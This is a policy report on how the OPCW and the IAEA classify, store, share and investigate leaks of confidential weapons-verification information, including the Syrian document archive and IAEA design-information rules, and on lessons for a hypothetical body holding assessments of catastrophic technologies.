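# How the OPCW and the IAEA keep confidential weapons information, and whether a body holding assessments of catastrophic technologies could copy them

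## What the two agencies hold and why states give it to them

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check whether states keep their promises about chemical and nuclear weapons, respectively. This requires collecting information that governments and companies would not give to a rival, such as what a chemical plant makes and in what quantity, how a nuclear facility is laid out, and where a stockpile is kept. Both agencies have rules on who may read this information, where staff must keep it and who may release it. Spies, leakers and the agencies' own member states have tested those rules, and the results are relevant to any future body in which many states would jointly hold restricted assessments of technologies that could cause a catastrophe.

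### The two agencies

The OPCW, based in The Hague, carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production, possession, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons. The treaty opened for signature in January 1993, after two decades of what *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, called "arduous negotiations", and came into force in 1997. It has 193 member states, according to the OPCW's *Working together for a world free of chemical weapons*. All of them sit in the Conference of the States Parties, which elects a 41-member Executive Council for two-year terms. The OPCW's *Executive Council* lists the criteria for the Council's membership: geography, political and security interests, and, unusually for an arms control body, the importance of the chemical industry. The Council supervises the Technical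 Secretariat, the permanent staff led by a Director General. The Secretariat's inspectors watch states destroy old weapons, and they visit commercial plants to check that nobody there is making new ones. In August 2026 they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in Syria, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026), which quotes the current Director General, Sabrina Dallafior. The Assad government had left those bombs out of its declaration, the formal statement in which a state lists the materials, sites and activities that a treaty covers.

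The IAEA, in Vienna, is forty years older than the OPCW, and it promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy as well as policing it. Its founding treaty, the Statute, took effect in July 1957. ABC 17 News put its membership at 181 states in December 2025, with about 2,500 employees and a Board of Governors of 35 countries that meets five times a year. Every member has a seat in the General Conference. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces seven decades of negotiation over who gets a seat on the Board.

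The agency's policing consists of safeguards: accounting, inspection and monitoring to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Joining the IAEA does not oblige a state to accept them. As Rockwood (2013), in *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards*, explains, a state must consent, usually by signing a separate agreement with the agency, though the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 requires every party without nuclear weapons to sign one. The Statute then entitles inspectors to examine the design of facilities, to call for operating records, and to reach the places, data and people they need to account for the material. The scale of the work is considerable. In 2025 the agency made nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, collected nearly 1,000 samples, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running, bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and checked more than 24,000 seals, according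 to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). (The number of states exceeds the membership because a state can accept safeguards without joining.)

### Kinds of information

Much of what the agencies hold comes from states reporting on themselves. A company tells its government how many tonnes of a listed chemical it made last year, and the government includes the figure in its annual declaration to the OPCW. Governments also give the IAEA design information, which describes a civil facility such as a reactor or fuel plant so that the agency can plan where to put its cameras and seals. Nobody could build a weapon from design information, and a leak would mainly harm the state or company that supplied it.

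Inspectors also see things that nobody meant to show them. An inspector confirming that a plant makes no weapons may notice an unusual arrangement of equipment, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought that just seeing it could greatly help a competitor. Its examples of what a chemical company might lose include a new catalyst, the order and timing with which chemicals enter a reactor, and the customer list. The same problem arises at military sites, where the stakes are higher. During the negotiations, Britain held four trial inspections at its own military facilities and concluded that inspectors could work effectively even at sites where nuclear weapons were stored, according to *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco 1991).

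Third-party information comes from one government and concerns another. An intelligence service may pass on photographs or documents suggesting that another state has an undeclared site. The best-known example is the material that several governments gave the IAEA about Iran's past nuclear work. The agency then has obligations to two states with conflicting interests. The supplier wants its source kept secret, while the accused state wants to see the evidence and may well call it a forgery.

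The agencies also come across know-how that would help someone build a weapon, such as the nuclear weapon drawings that Libya obtained from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. States are not required to include such documents in routine declarations. Agencies find them while investigating a particular state and have to decide quickly what to do with them. The drawings would be as useful to a third country or a private group as they were to Libya, so the harm from a leak hardly depends on whose secret it was.

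An agency's own analysis mixes all of these. A paper concluding that a state's declaration is incomplete might draw on the state's production figures, a sample that an inspector took, a tip from a foreign government, and an analyst's knowledge of what a weapons programme would need. Such a paper is at least as sensitive as the most sensitive thing in it, and can be more so. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a 1992 study for the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, found that a trained engineer could work out a company's technological secrets from its reports to American regulators, by combining items that did not need protection individually. Those reports were domestic, but an agency that compiles declarations from a whole industry, year after year, combines information as part of its job.

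### The disclosure bargain

A government that has no chemical weapons may want its neighbours to believe it. The proof is in its factories and military depots, but opening all of them to the neighbours would also reveal much that has nothing to do with chemical weapons. The government instead opens them to an agency and discloses enough to show compliance, and the agency promises to ask for little information and keep it confidential.

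The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which is part of the convention, puts this into treaty language. The agency may require only the minimum information it needs for its work. Inspectors may not keep records of things they learn incidentally that have no bearing on compliance, and staff may not disclose confidential information even after they leave. States may take whatever measures they think necessary to protect confidentiality, provided they still demonstrate compliance. For example, a plant manager may put a sheet over a machine, but the government must then find some other way to satisfy the inspectors about it. The IAEA's model safeguards agreement contains similar promises to limit what the agency asks for and to keep it confidential.

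Neither side keeps to the bargain for long if the other breaks it. If an agency leaks, governments start to put less detail in their declarations and dispute inspectors' access, and inspectors reach fewer firm conclusions. If governments hold back, the agency has to press for more access and rely more on foreign intelligence services, which it promised not to do. Greco warned while the convention was still a draft that states that use inspection rights for anything except judging compliance breed a suspicion that will "sooner or later" undermine the confidence on which the treaty rests.

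Secrecy can also go too far, and Greco used the IAEA as an example. By 1991 the agency had a good reputation for discretion, with few alleged cases of staff misconduct and none very significant. But critics doubted that it could give early warning of a state moving towards nuclear weapons, and they wanted it to tell the public more. An agency that never leaks can still fail the states that fund it if it discloses too little for anyone to judge whether its inspections work, so the absence of leaks alone is poor evidence of a good confidentiality regime.

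In practice, a state also often cannot tell whether the agency has kept its word. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that a company may learn that its process has been stolen only when a foreign competitor brings out a similar product at a lower price. By then nobody can recover the secret, and it is hard to prove where the leak occurred.

### Why the chemical industry's fears counted

Earlier arms control treaties dealt mostly with weapons already in military hands and barely affected private industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention had to cover industry too, because nearly all the chemicals used to make chemical weapons are also used to make products such as pesticides, medicines, plastics and paints. The United States alone had roughly 20,000 chemical manufacturing plants, with about a third of the world's production capacity. Any serious check required multinational teams to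 enter plants like these, and some inspectors might come from a competitor's country.

The owners mostly feared losing unpatented information. The basic recipes for most bulk chemicals are in print, so a company's advantage often lies in small improvements in yield, purity or cost. Many of these are too modest to patent, and a patent would publish them anyway. Secrecy is then the only protection, and it ends once the information leaks. The Office of Technology Assessment cited a 1992 survey in which eight of eleven chemical companies reported a total of 21 attempts to steal proprietary information, six of which had cost them $86.25 million. Eleven companies is a small sample, and the office acknowledged that firms that had suffered a theft were probably more likely to answer. Still, it judged that treaty inspections might add only marginally to the threat, because industrial spies had so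 many other methods, and that companies could manage the risk with preparation.

Part of the American chemical industry had made chemical weapons in the First World War and lobbied successfully against Senate ratification of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned their use. The outcry over napalm and Agent Orange in Vietnam led the industry to reconsider. In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association came out for a global ban. The Office of Technology Assessment gave three reasons: the association's members no longer made such weapons, opposing a ban would look terrible, and a treaty that industry had helped to write would suit it better than one written without it. In September 1989 a conference in Canberra brought the diplomats together with representatives of about 95 per cent of the world's chemical production capacity. An industry forum then met regularly with the negotiators in Geneva,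 and its advice led to several provisions that limit how intrusive inspections can be and protect proprietary information.

In June 1991 the trade associations asked for more inspection. They proposed random visits to every plant in the world capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients, in place of a regime aimed at a short list of chemicals whose producers were mostly Western. Any one plant would seldom be inspected, and competitors abroad would carry the same burden. In return the companies wanted procedures that kept their secrets safe. Negotiators widened the regime, though by less than industry had suggested. The United States had first favoured the idea but grew worried about sensitive military sites that made or stored the listed chemicals, and its negotiators narrowed the definition of the facilities covered.

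Both industry and governments shaped the confidentiality regime. Participants at a meeting of the Pugwash movement, a network of scientists concerned with disarmament, gave industry most of the credit. According to Pugwash's *Noordwijk meeting on CWC Implementation* (1998), they noted that the regime existed primarily to protect business information and "was never intended to perpetuate secrecy in the field of chemical weapons". But according to a footnote in the Office of Technology Assessment's study, American negotiators liked to talk about trade secrets when the much greater problem was shielding national security information from foreign spies. The two accounts are compatible if they are applied to different kinds of inspection. Companies had most influence over routine visits to commercial plants, while the dispute about military secrets centred on challenge inspections, which one state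 can demand of another at short notice. The proposal for a separate confidentiality annex came from a government, France, in 1989, and the finished text covers both civil and military facilities.

Industry's influence is still clear in the current US regulation. *Part 718*, issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, treats pricing data, research data, any chemical structure and any plant design as confidential business information under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

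### What an assessment body would hold

In this report, an assessment body is a hypothetical multinational organisation that holds restricted assessments of technologies that could cause catastrophe. It might hold one paper on how close a small group with ordinary laboratory equipment could come to making a pandemic pathogen and which obstacles remain, and another on how far an AI system removes those obstacles.

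A declaration describes what a state has done, whereas an assessment of a catastrophic technology would describe a danger that is much the same whichever state writes it down. Under the OPCW's annex, a state can designate information about itself as confidential and can consent to its release. An assessment might draw on contributions from a dozen states and refer to none in particular, so it is unclear whose consent would be needed to release it. A leak could also harm people outside the body's member states. A stolen production figure hurts a company, but a stolen assessment could help someone attack people whose governments never joined.

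An assessment body would also find it harder to keep the promise to ask for little. An inspector can often establish that a paint plant makes no weapons without learning how it makes paint, but an assessment without its technical reasoning may be too vague for anyone to check or act on. The OPCW routinely gives its members one another's declarations, because states that read them gain confidence in their neighbours. Circulating assessments widely would not have the same benefit. Each extra reader of a paper on a danger adds some risk, and the warning is useful only to readers who can act on it. Keeping weapons knowledge secret would also be a large part of an assessment body's job, whereas the chemical regime, if the Pugwash participants were right, was never meant to do this.

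The agencies' everyday handling of declarations is therefore a weaker guide than its volume suggests. Their experience with weapon drawings, foreign intelligence and their own disputed analysis comes closer, and there is much less of it. Five questions apply to every such case:

- Who could read the information?
- Where did the agency, or the state, keep it?
- What failed?
- Who took the blame?
- What changed afterwards?

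What failed and who was blamed are separate questions because blame often doesn't match the actual failure. A government that dislikes an agency's findings has a motive to accuse the inspectors of leaking, whether or not they did, and an agency facing criticism may find it easier to discipline an employee than to admit that its rules were bad.

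## The OPCW's confidentiality rules

An inspector at a pesticide factory may ask for the process flow diagram, a drawing that shows how chemicals move from one vessel to the next. The diagram helps the inspector judge whether the plant could make a weapon, but a competitor would also pay for it. Two texts govern what the inspector may do with it. The Confidentiality Annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out the principles in 23 paragraphs. The OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality, which the member states adopted in May 1997 and amended in 2005 and 2017, adds to them. The current version (OPCW, 2017) covers nearly every stage of handling such a document, from when an inspector first sees it to when it is destroyed in front of a witness.

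### What counts as confidential

Information is confidential under the Annex if it meets either of two tests:

- The state that supplied the information, and to which the information refers, designates it as confidential.
- The Director-General judges that unauthorised disclosure "could reasonably be expected to cause damage" to the state it refers to, or to the mechanisms for carrying out the convention.

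The factory's diagram meets the first test as soon as the government says the diagram is confidential, and the government need not give reasons. But it may not use that label to hide a violation or to withhold information that the convention requires it to share.

The first test covers only information that comes from the state it describes. A tip from one government about another fails it, whatever the supplier wants, so protection of the tip starts with the Director-General's judgement. Neither test mentions harm to people in general. An analysis of a dangerous technology that referred to no particular state could qualify only if disclosing it would threaten the "mechanisms" of the convention, which would be hard to argue. The Policy partly fixes this by having the Director-General also consider possible damage to companies and individuals, and whether disclosure would give anyone a "particular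 or selective advantage". That phrase seems to have been written with business competitors in mind, but it would also cover someone planning to poison people. The Director-General weighs these risks against the needs of verification and the benefit of telling the public how the convention works.

### Three classes and the need to know

Once information counts as confidential, it goes into one of three classes, which the Policy defines by the harm a leak would do.

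| Class | Harm from unauthorised disclosure | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Would be prejudicial to the convention's effectiveness or credibility, or to the interests of a state, company or person | Routine confidential letters, general reports on verification |
| OPCW Protected | May cause substantial damage to those interests | Inspection reports, inspection plans, unpublished technical information about production |
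| OPCW Highly Protected | Would cause serious damage to the convention or its aims, to national security or to commercial secrecy | Process flow diagrams, samples and their analysis, site photographs, customer lists |

A state may place its declarations in any of the three classification levels. Material outside all three is "not classified", but the Secretariat can release it only through a separate procedure.

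A document's class determines how staff lock it up, copy it and carry it. Who may read it depends instead on need-to-know, the rule that a reader must require the information for a defined task. A junior analyst who is checking the inspection of the pesticide factory may read its diagram, but a senior manager with no work on that factory may not. Rank does not entitle anyone to read a document, including members of the OPCW's governing bodies. The Director-General decides disputed cases.

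For Highly Protected documents, a supervisor must set out in writing, case by case, what each reader may see. Anyone copying a document needs the recorded consent of an authorised senior colleague, or a standing order, and each copy is numbered. The Secretariat logs who has had access and when. Deciding access separately from classification limits how much a single traitor can take. If clearance for the top class gave access to everything in it, one bad appointment could expose the diagrams of every plant the OPCW had ever inspected.

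### From the plant to the shredder

The diagram is usually safest at the factory. Under the Annex, papers that inspectors need only for one facility may stay locked up there. The inspectors read them during the visit, give them at least the protection required for the highest classification, and leave them behind. In this on-premises examination, the agency keeps no copy, so the Secretariat never has to classify the diagram and a spy in The Hague cannot steal it. But an analyst who later doubts the inspectors' conclusion cannot look at the diagram again without another visit, and then has to trust that the factory brings out the same one.

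Inspectors also learn information they do not need. Under the Policy, they may not share it, even with the rest of their team, and must return any physical record to the state or destroy it under the state's supervision. "Information" includes samples, the chemicals in dust, and whatever an inspector's clothes might pick up. Inspectors may therefore have to change clothes, clean their instruments, or send equipment to The Hague under joint seal to be decontaminated while a representative of the state watches. If none of these measures works, the equipment stays at the plant.

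If the inspectors do need the diagram in The Hague, they give the state a copy of whatever they take. Material that the state regards as confidential may leave the site only if the state consents or has received such a copy. But the state cannot keep a fact out of the preliminary findings if, after full consultation, the inspectors still maintain that it bears on compliance.

The government also chooses the class, and can do so on the spot. If it doesn't choose one, the inspectors treat sensitive material as Highly Protected. Nobody in the Secretariat may then lower or remove the class without the state's written consent. This is called originator control, which means that whoever supplied the information decides its classification and release. The rule also covers pieces of the diagram that an analyst has copied into an OPCW report. The report must carry at least the class of its most sensitive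 source, and sometimes a higher one.

These rules work well for a report on one factory in one country, but they are awkward for a paper that draws on a dozen countries' secrets, because each supplier must agree before the Secretariat can downgrade its part. The Policy partly addresses this with portion marking, in which the author classifies each paragraph separately so that a colleague can later remove the sensitive ones. If an assessment body copied originator control, any contributor could delay the sharing of a warning.

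In The Hague, staff store the diagram under a code so that, as far as verification allows, the file does not directly identify the factory. An expert who stole the file might still recognise the plant from what it makes. The Secretariat also has to give the state at least 30 days' notice before it clears an employee to read confidential information about activities there. The rule does not let the state veto office staff, but it gives the state time to object to anyone it distrusts. For inspectors, the notice proposing them for the job is enough. The Secretariat also keeps a register of the staff who regularly see information about each state.

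A state may set an end date for the classification when it hands over the diagram. Otherwise the classification lasts indefinitely. The Director-General may from time to time ask states to agree to declassify old records, partly to reduce the size of the archive. Even a declassified paper needs separate approval before it can go outside the organisation. The Policy leaves the methods of destruction to an administrative directive, which must provide for witnesses, a register of what staff destroy, and reports on highly classified material from states. There is no general deadline for destruction, so the diagram may stay at the OPCW until someone asks for its removal.

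### Declarations go to everyone

Declarations are exempt from most of these restrictions. Paragraph 2(b) of the Annex requires the Secretariat to supply member states routinely with the data they need to be sure that the others are complying. The data include every state's initial and annual declarations, whatever their classification, so any member may have a copy of a declaration that another government has marked Highly Protected. The Policy reconciles this with need-to-know by stating that every member state has an "unconditional" need to know.

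The rule helps neighbours to trust one another, but it means that the OPCW's locks and logs protect a declaration only until it is delivered. After that, the declaration is only as safe as the weakest of up to 193 national systems. A receiving government must protect the document at least as well as its own comparable secrets. On request, it must also explain how it does so and name the people who received the document. But the minimum acceptable answer is a confirmation that the government meets the standard, so the arrangement relies mostly on trust.

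In a supplement to its handbook on declarations, the OPCW (2008) told governments not to send classified papers by e-mail, post, courier or ordinary fax. Instead, a diplomat had to make an appointment, go to a particular room at headquarters, and hand the document to two staff members, who checked the diplomat's OPCW identity card and signed a receipt. When a document was ready for a state to collect, the Secretariat sent a fax saying so, which left out the title if that was confidential. Each state received one copy of any confidential paper for a meeting of the governing bodies, and staff could not make it another. The 2017 Policy provides for secure e-mail and file transfer, so states may now deliver and collect fewer documents in person.

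Such wide circulation is tolerable because a declaration needs to contain little. The other members receive the factory's annual production figure but not its flow diagram, which the manager keeps in a safe.

### When something leaks

The Policy defines a breach as any unauthorised disclosure of OPCW information, whatever its intention or effect. It defines a violation as a failure to follow the procedures in a way that creates a clear risk of disclosure, even if none follows. An analyst who left the diagram in an unlocked meeting room overnight might commit a violation without a breach.

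The Director-General must investigate if there is sufficient indication of a violation, or if a member state alleges a breach. A company that suspects a leak cannot require an investigation itself. It must persuade its government to complain or persuade the Director-General that the indications are sufficient.

The investigation begins with a preliminary review to decide whether there is a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence that, if true, could lead a reasonable decision-maker to find a violation. If there isn't, the Director-General may close the matter. If there is, and the case affects a state's interests, the Director-General tells the Executive Council that an investigation is under way. Investigators may not use coercion, but they can interview staff, examine records, and ask governments how they have handled information the OPCW gave them.

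From this point the Director-General can also take interim measures against a suspected employee: removing some duties, cutting off access to certain information, stopping pay or, in a serious case, suspending the employee. The employee receives a registered letter stating the grounds for the measures and how to appeal. Stopping someone's pay before any finding of guilt is harsh, particularly since the suspicion may have come from a government that is in a dispute with the inspectors. If a case lasts longer than three months, the parties receive a progress report but the suspects do not.

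The Director-General then writes the final report in two forms. The full form sets out the facts in detail and goes only to those directly involved, including the accused employee and the state that complained. The modified form leaves out confidential material and private details about staff, and any member state may ask for it. Both should propose improvements to the rules where possible. If the investigation finds no breach or violation, the report must clear the accused. This arrangement avoids disclosing the leaked information again, but most member states have to judge the case from a version that the Director-General has edited. The Director-General is also responsible for protecting the information, directing the investigation and deciding the punishment.

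Punishments depend on who did it. Serving staff face discipline under the staff rules and can appeal. For former staff, the Director-General can choose a written censure, a ban on future employment at the OPCW, or the loss of entitlements such as those from the Provident Fund, and need not first ask the committee that normally advises on discipline. (Documents that leaked from the investigation of the 2018 attack at Douma, in Syria, later made the conduct of former inspectors a live question.)

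Under the Policy, the Director-General may waive an international official's immunity from prosecution if the breach is serious, the investigation has established who was responsible, and somebody has suffered damage as a result. The OPCW has no court, so a member state must then bring the case under its own law. The Preparatory Commission for the OPCW's *Expert Group on Confidentiality Eighth Report* (1995) lists, among the group's unfinished tasks, the question of what should happen if several countries could prosecute the same person. The current Policy still leaves jurisdiction to the states concerned, case by case.

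If a government is the source of the leak, the consequences are vaguer. The government must help the Director-General resolve the matter and take appropriate legal action at home, and the Director-General may ask the Executive Council for further action. An employee who leaks can lose a job, savings and immunity, but there is no list of penalties for a state.

Every year the Director-General must report to the member states on the volume of confidential material, any losses, and any breaches or alleged breaches, with the action taken. Auditors from the Office of Internal Oversight check the confidentiality system separately from the office that runs it.

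### Liability and the duty of silence

If the diagram reaches a competitor through an OPCW employee, the factory's owner cannot recover the loss from the OPCW, because under the Annex the organisation is not liable for breaches of confidentiality by members of the Secretariat. The 1995 expert group had compensation on its agenda, but no delegation had made a further proposal, and the Preparatory Commission's report recommended more study. The resulting Policy prescribes no compensation scheme and leaves the matter to national measures or to any separate agreement between a state and the OPCW.

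One argument for the exemption is that member governments fund the OPCW, so all of them would have to help pay a large award to one company. Another is that the company would have to reveal more of its secret to prove what it was worth. But the exemption also means that the OPCW, which is best placed to prevent a leak, pays nothing when one occurs. The OPCW is still under pressure to keep governments' trust, but a small foreign company whose process has been stolen can apply little of that pressure.

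The duty of silence is also less firm than it first appears. The Annex's ban on disclosure by former staff has no end date. Two paragraphs later, the Annex requires staff to sign individual secrecy agreements, but these cover only their employment and the five years after it, so the ban outlasts the agreements.

In year six a former inspector who remembers the diagram is still forbidden to describe it, but the ban is harder to enforce. The Policy tells the Director-General to look at the secrecy agreement for possible use in legal action, but by then the agreement has expired. A ban on future employment or the loss of OPCW savings would hardly deter someone who has retired and withdrawn the money. Prosecution remains possible if a country has a suitable law. Five years may be long enough to protect a factory process, since competitors catch up and plants change. Knowledge of how to make a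 weapon can stay dangerous for a career or longer, so an assessment body would need an obligation under national law that lasts as long as the danger.

### The Confidentiality Commission

A state dissatisfied with the Director-General's report can ask the Commission for the Settlement of Disputes Related to Confidentiality, usually called the Confidentiality Commission, to consider the case. The Annex created it for breaches that involve both a state and the organisation. It can also hear disputes that the Conference refers to it and disputes between two states that choose to use it.

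The Commission has 20 members, four from each of the OPCW's five regional groups. Governments nominate them, the Conference appoints them, and they serve in a personal capacity for at most three consecutive two-year terms, according to *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025). Members for the May 2025 to April 2027 term include nationals of China, Iran, Russia and the United Kingdom.

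The Confidentiality Commission's first job in any dispute is to find a settlement that both sides accept, preferably by mediation, for which it can form a committee with one member from each region. If mediation fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations. It can issue a binding decision only in a dispute between two states that have both agreed to arbitration beforehand. The Commission exists chiefly to handle complaints that the OPCW leaked a state's secrets, but it cannot issue a ruling in those cases that binds the OPCW. India recorded reservations in 1995 when the Preparatory Commission's experts agreed on the Confidentiality Commission's draft rules.

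Under the Policy, the Commission must tell each regular session of the Conference what kinds of dispute it has considered and how many it has resolved. *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, from October 2025, describes the disputes that the Commission may hear but mentions no case, which leaves open whether it has ever heard one. If it has heard none, that would not mean that nothing has leaked. A government that had traced a leak to the OPCW might still hesitate to bring a dispute, because a hearing would show the disputed material to more people, including nationals of its rivals, and could produce at most a settlement or a recommendation.

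### The Syrian archive

The rules now apply to a large collection of documents from Syria. On 15 January 2026 the authorities that replaced the Assad government gave an OPCW team in Damascus 34 sealed cardboard boxes of documents. They handed over three more boxes, containing more than 7,500 pages, on 4 March, according to the May edition of the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), a monthly report to the Executive Council. The Secretariat scanned the papers, returned them to Syria, and is analysing the electronic copies in The Hague. The February edition (OPCW, 2026) says that staff would translate and analyse the documents in the first 34 boxes before deciding which were relevant. Staff had also collected over 6,000 documents at the sites they visited.

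Estimates of the total vary, partly because some count pages and others documents. A speaker at the UN Security Council said there were more than 60,000 pages, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). By October, the Syrian state news agency was reporting about 100,000 documents (Jeles, 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program*). The agency's Turkish service attributed that number to Nidal Şeyhani, who directs a Syrian centre that documents chemical violations (Knesawi, 2026, *Suriye, Devrik Rejimin Kimyasal Programına İlişkin 100 Bin Belgeyi OPCW'ye Sundu*). Neither figure is a count of the 37 boxes alone.

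At the pesticide factory, inspectors first check whether a document bears on compliance and leave it alone if it doesn't. In Syria, the Secretariat reverses this order. It asked for copies of all documentation and archival material found at declared and suspected weapons sites, and it scans the material before judging its relevance. It has good reason to do so. After twelve years of questions, the OPCW still could not regard Syria's declaration as accurate and complete, with 19 of 26 outstanding issues still open and more than 100 undeclared locations that may have had a part in the weapons programme. Nor could inspectors have sorted thousands of untranslated pages on site in Damascus. But a promise to collect only the minimum means much less when the agency has to read everything to know what the minimum is.

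Keeping the papers in Syria for on-premises examination would also have been risky. In August 2025 former Syrian weapons experts told the Secretariat about 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo. The OPCW recorded that the cylinders were gone when a team arrived in January 2026, and that Syrian officials said a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. On 17 March the OPCW's staff had to leave the country because of the security situation. The scans allow work to continue in The Hague and would survive the loss of the originals, but they also create a second place from which the information could be stolen.

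The Secretariat may also have to keep the papers for a long time, because it has a standing mandate to preserve information and pass it to the UN mechanism that helps prosecutors pursue the worst crimes of the Syrian war. It can therefore hardly destroy anything early that could serve as evidence, although early destruction is normally the surest way to protect a secret.

The hardest problem is that the boxes might contain instructions that would help someone start another chemical weapons programme. If Syria did not classify the papers, any sensitive material in them gets the highest classification by default under the Policy. But because Syria supplied the papers, it may choose a lower classification, now or later. The Director-General can consult the Syrian government about the consequences before confirming such a change, but under the Policy must then carry it out.

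## The IAEA's rules for safeguards and design information

The IAEA has no equivalent of the OPCW's Confidentiality Annex. Its promises to keep secret what states tell it, such as the layout of a nuclear plant, are in one clause of its Statute, two paragraphs of a model agreement and one article of a later protocol. Governments wrote these over four decades. Most of the detailed rules are in papers for the Board of Governors, which are mostly not public.

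### The legal layers

Article VII.F of the IAEA Statute forbids the Director General and staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information that they learn through their official duties. The clause binds these individuals but does not specify what the agency as an institution may pass to its members. The Statute also provides for disclosure when a state violates its safeguards agreement. Rockwood explains that the agency can then report the violation to all IAEA members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly.

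The agency's duty of secrecy comes from its safeguards agreements. Most of these follow a 1972 model, INFCIRC/153, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints. Under paragraph 5, the agency must take "every precaution" to keep companies' secrets, and anything else it learns in confidence, from getting out. The agency may not publish what it learns under the agreement or give it to any state, organisation or person, with two exceptions. It may give specific information to the Board and to staff who need it for their safeguards duties, but only as far as the agency's responsibilities require.

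Paragraph 5 also lets the agency publish summaries of the nuclear material under safeguards if the Board decides to and the states directly concerned agree. Under the 1965 safeguards rules, the Board could publish summary lists without asking anyone, and could publish other information if the states concerned agreed. The 1972 model required their agreement for summaries too and dropped the provision for publishing anything else. In practice the summaries contain little. The standard working arrangements let the agency publish the approximate amounts and types of material in a country and a list of the facilities that hold it.

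The exception for the Board is broad because the Board consists of 35 governments. They may include a rival to whom a state would never show its reactor records. When the Director General reports a problem, the report has to contain enough evidence to persuade the Board, and the state under suspicion cannot choose what to leave out.

The Board approved the Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540) in May 1997, after Iraq's hidden nuclear programme had shown that checking declared material was not enough. A state that accepts the protocol must also describe every building on its nuclear sites, research that uses no nuclear material, its nuclear plans for the next ten years, and its exports of specialised equipment. Because this gives the agency much more information, Article 15 obliges it to maintain a "stringent regime" against disclosure. The regime must include principles and measures for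 handling confidential information, conditions of employment for staff, and procedures for actual or alleged breaches. The Board must approve the regime and review it periodically.

The article requires written rules and makes the Board responsible for them, but it doesn't add to the list of people who may receive information. By 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force and 144 of them also had an additional protocol, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The same regime protects the other 47, since it covers all confidential information that reaches the agency. But without a protocol they are not party to the article, so their own legal claim rests on paragraph 5.

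The protocol also lets a little information pass from one state to another through the agency. When an exporting state reports a sale of listed equipment, the agency may ask the importing state to confirm it. In asking, the agency reveals some of what the exporting state told it.

### From the first plan to the finished plant

A state submits design information to the agency in a questionnaire. It gives the facility's location, purpose and capacity, describes how nuclear material moves through the facility, shows the general layout of the important equipment, and explains how the operator measures and records the material. A competitor might learn something from the questionnaire, and so might a thief, since it shows where the material is.

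The deadlines are in Code 3.1 of the subsidiary arrangements, the detailed working rules that each state agrees with the agency. Under the original code a state could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, by which time the plant might be nearly finished. In 1992 the Board asked for design information much earlier, and the agency modified the code to match. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) sets out the modified version:

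| Stage | What the state sends | When |
|---|---|---|
| Facility that already exists | Completed questionnaire | Within 60 days of the safeguards agreement taking effect |
| Decision to build | Preliminary information | As soon as the state decides to build or to authorise building, whichever is earlier |
| Design work | Further details | As the design develops |
| Before construction | Completed questionnaire, from preliminary construction plans | At least 180 days before construction starts |
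| Before operation | Completed questionnaire, from the plant as built | At least 180 days before the first nuclear material arrives |
| Later alterations | Details of significant changes | As soon as the state decides to make them |

The first notice can contain very little detail. The guidance gives the example of a letter announcing two light water reactors of about 700 megawatts each. Early notice lets the agency ask for the design to include cameras and seals, which is cheaper than adding them later. It also means the agency may hold plans for a plant ten years before it opens, when the commercial value of the design is likely to be highest.

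Inspectors then visit to compare the building with the drawings. They may visit at any stage from before construction until the plant is fully decommissioned, with at least a week's notice. Where the Additional Protocol applies, during such a visit they can also ask for access to anywhere else on the site at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases.

The model agreement lists the purposes for which the agency may use the information, and all of them concern the accounting and monitoring of nuclear material. The main one is to divide the plant into material balance areas, zones for which the agency can draw up an account:

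material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a zone starts the year with 400 kilograms of uranium, receives 150 and ships 180. It should then hold 370. If the operator and the inspectors find only 368, the agency has to judge whether measurement error could explain the missing two kilograms. The agency needs the layout to draw up such an account, because it has to know where material enters, leaves and collects.

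The same method can protect a secret. If one step in the process is commercially sensitive, the state may ask for a special material balance area around it. Inspectors can then concentrate on what goes into the step and what comes out, and have less need to study what happens in between. (For visits under the Additional Protocol, states can also ask for managed access, which limits what inspectors see on the spot.)

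### Reading a document at the plant

Paragraph 8 of the model agreement limits the agency to the minimum information it needs. It also lets a state ask the agency to examine particularly sensitive design information on the state's own premises, so that the state doesn't have to send it to Vienna. The agency keeps no copy, as when OPCW inspectors read papers at a factory, but the document must remain available there so that the agency can readily examine it again.

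In the United States, *§ 75.13 Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* sets out how a company gets its drawing onto that list. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which issued the regulation and licenses civil nuclear plants, normally forwards to the IAEA everything that operators submit for safeguards. An operator who wants an exception must ask when submitting the document, identify the sensitive document or part, and give a full statement of reasons. The information must be something the company customarily keeps confidential.

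The NRC then weighs the company's competitive position against the American promise to cooperate with the IAEA. It also considers the IAEA's own duty to protect secrets, which weakens the operator's case for not sending a drawing to Vienna. If the NRC agrees to the request, it chooses a place where the IAEA can readily examine the document and tells the operator where that is.

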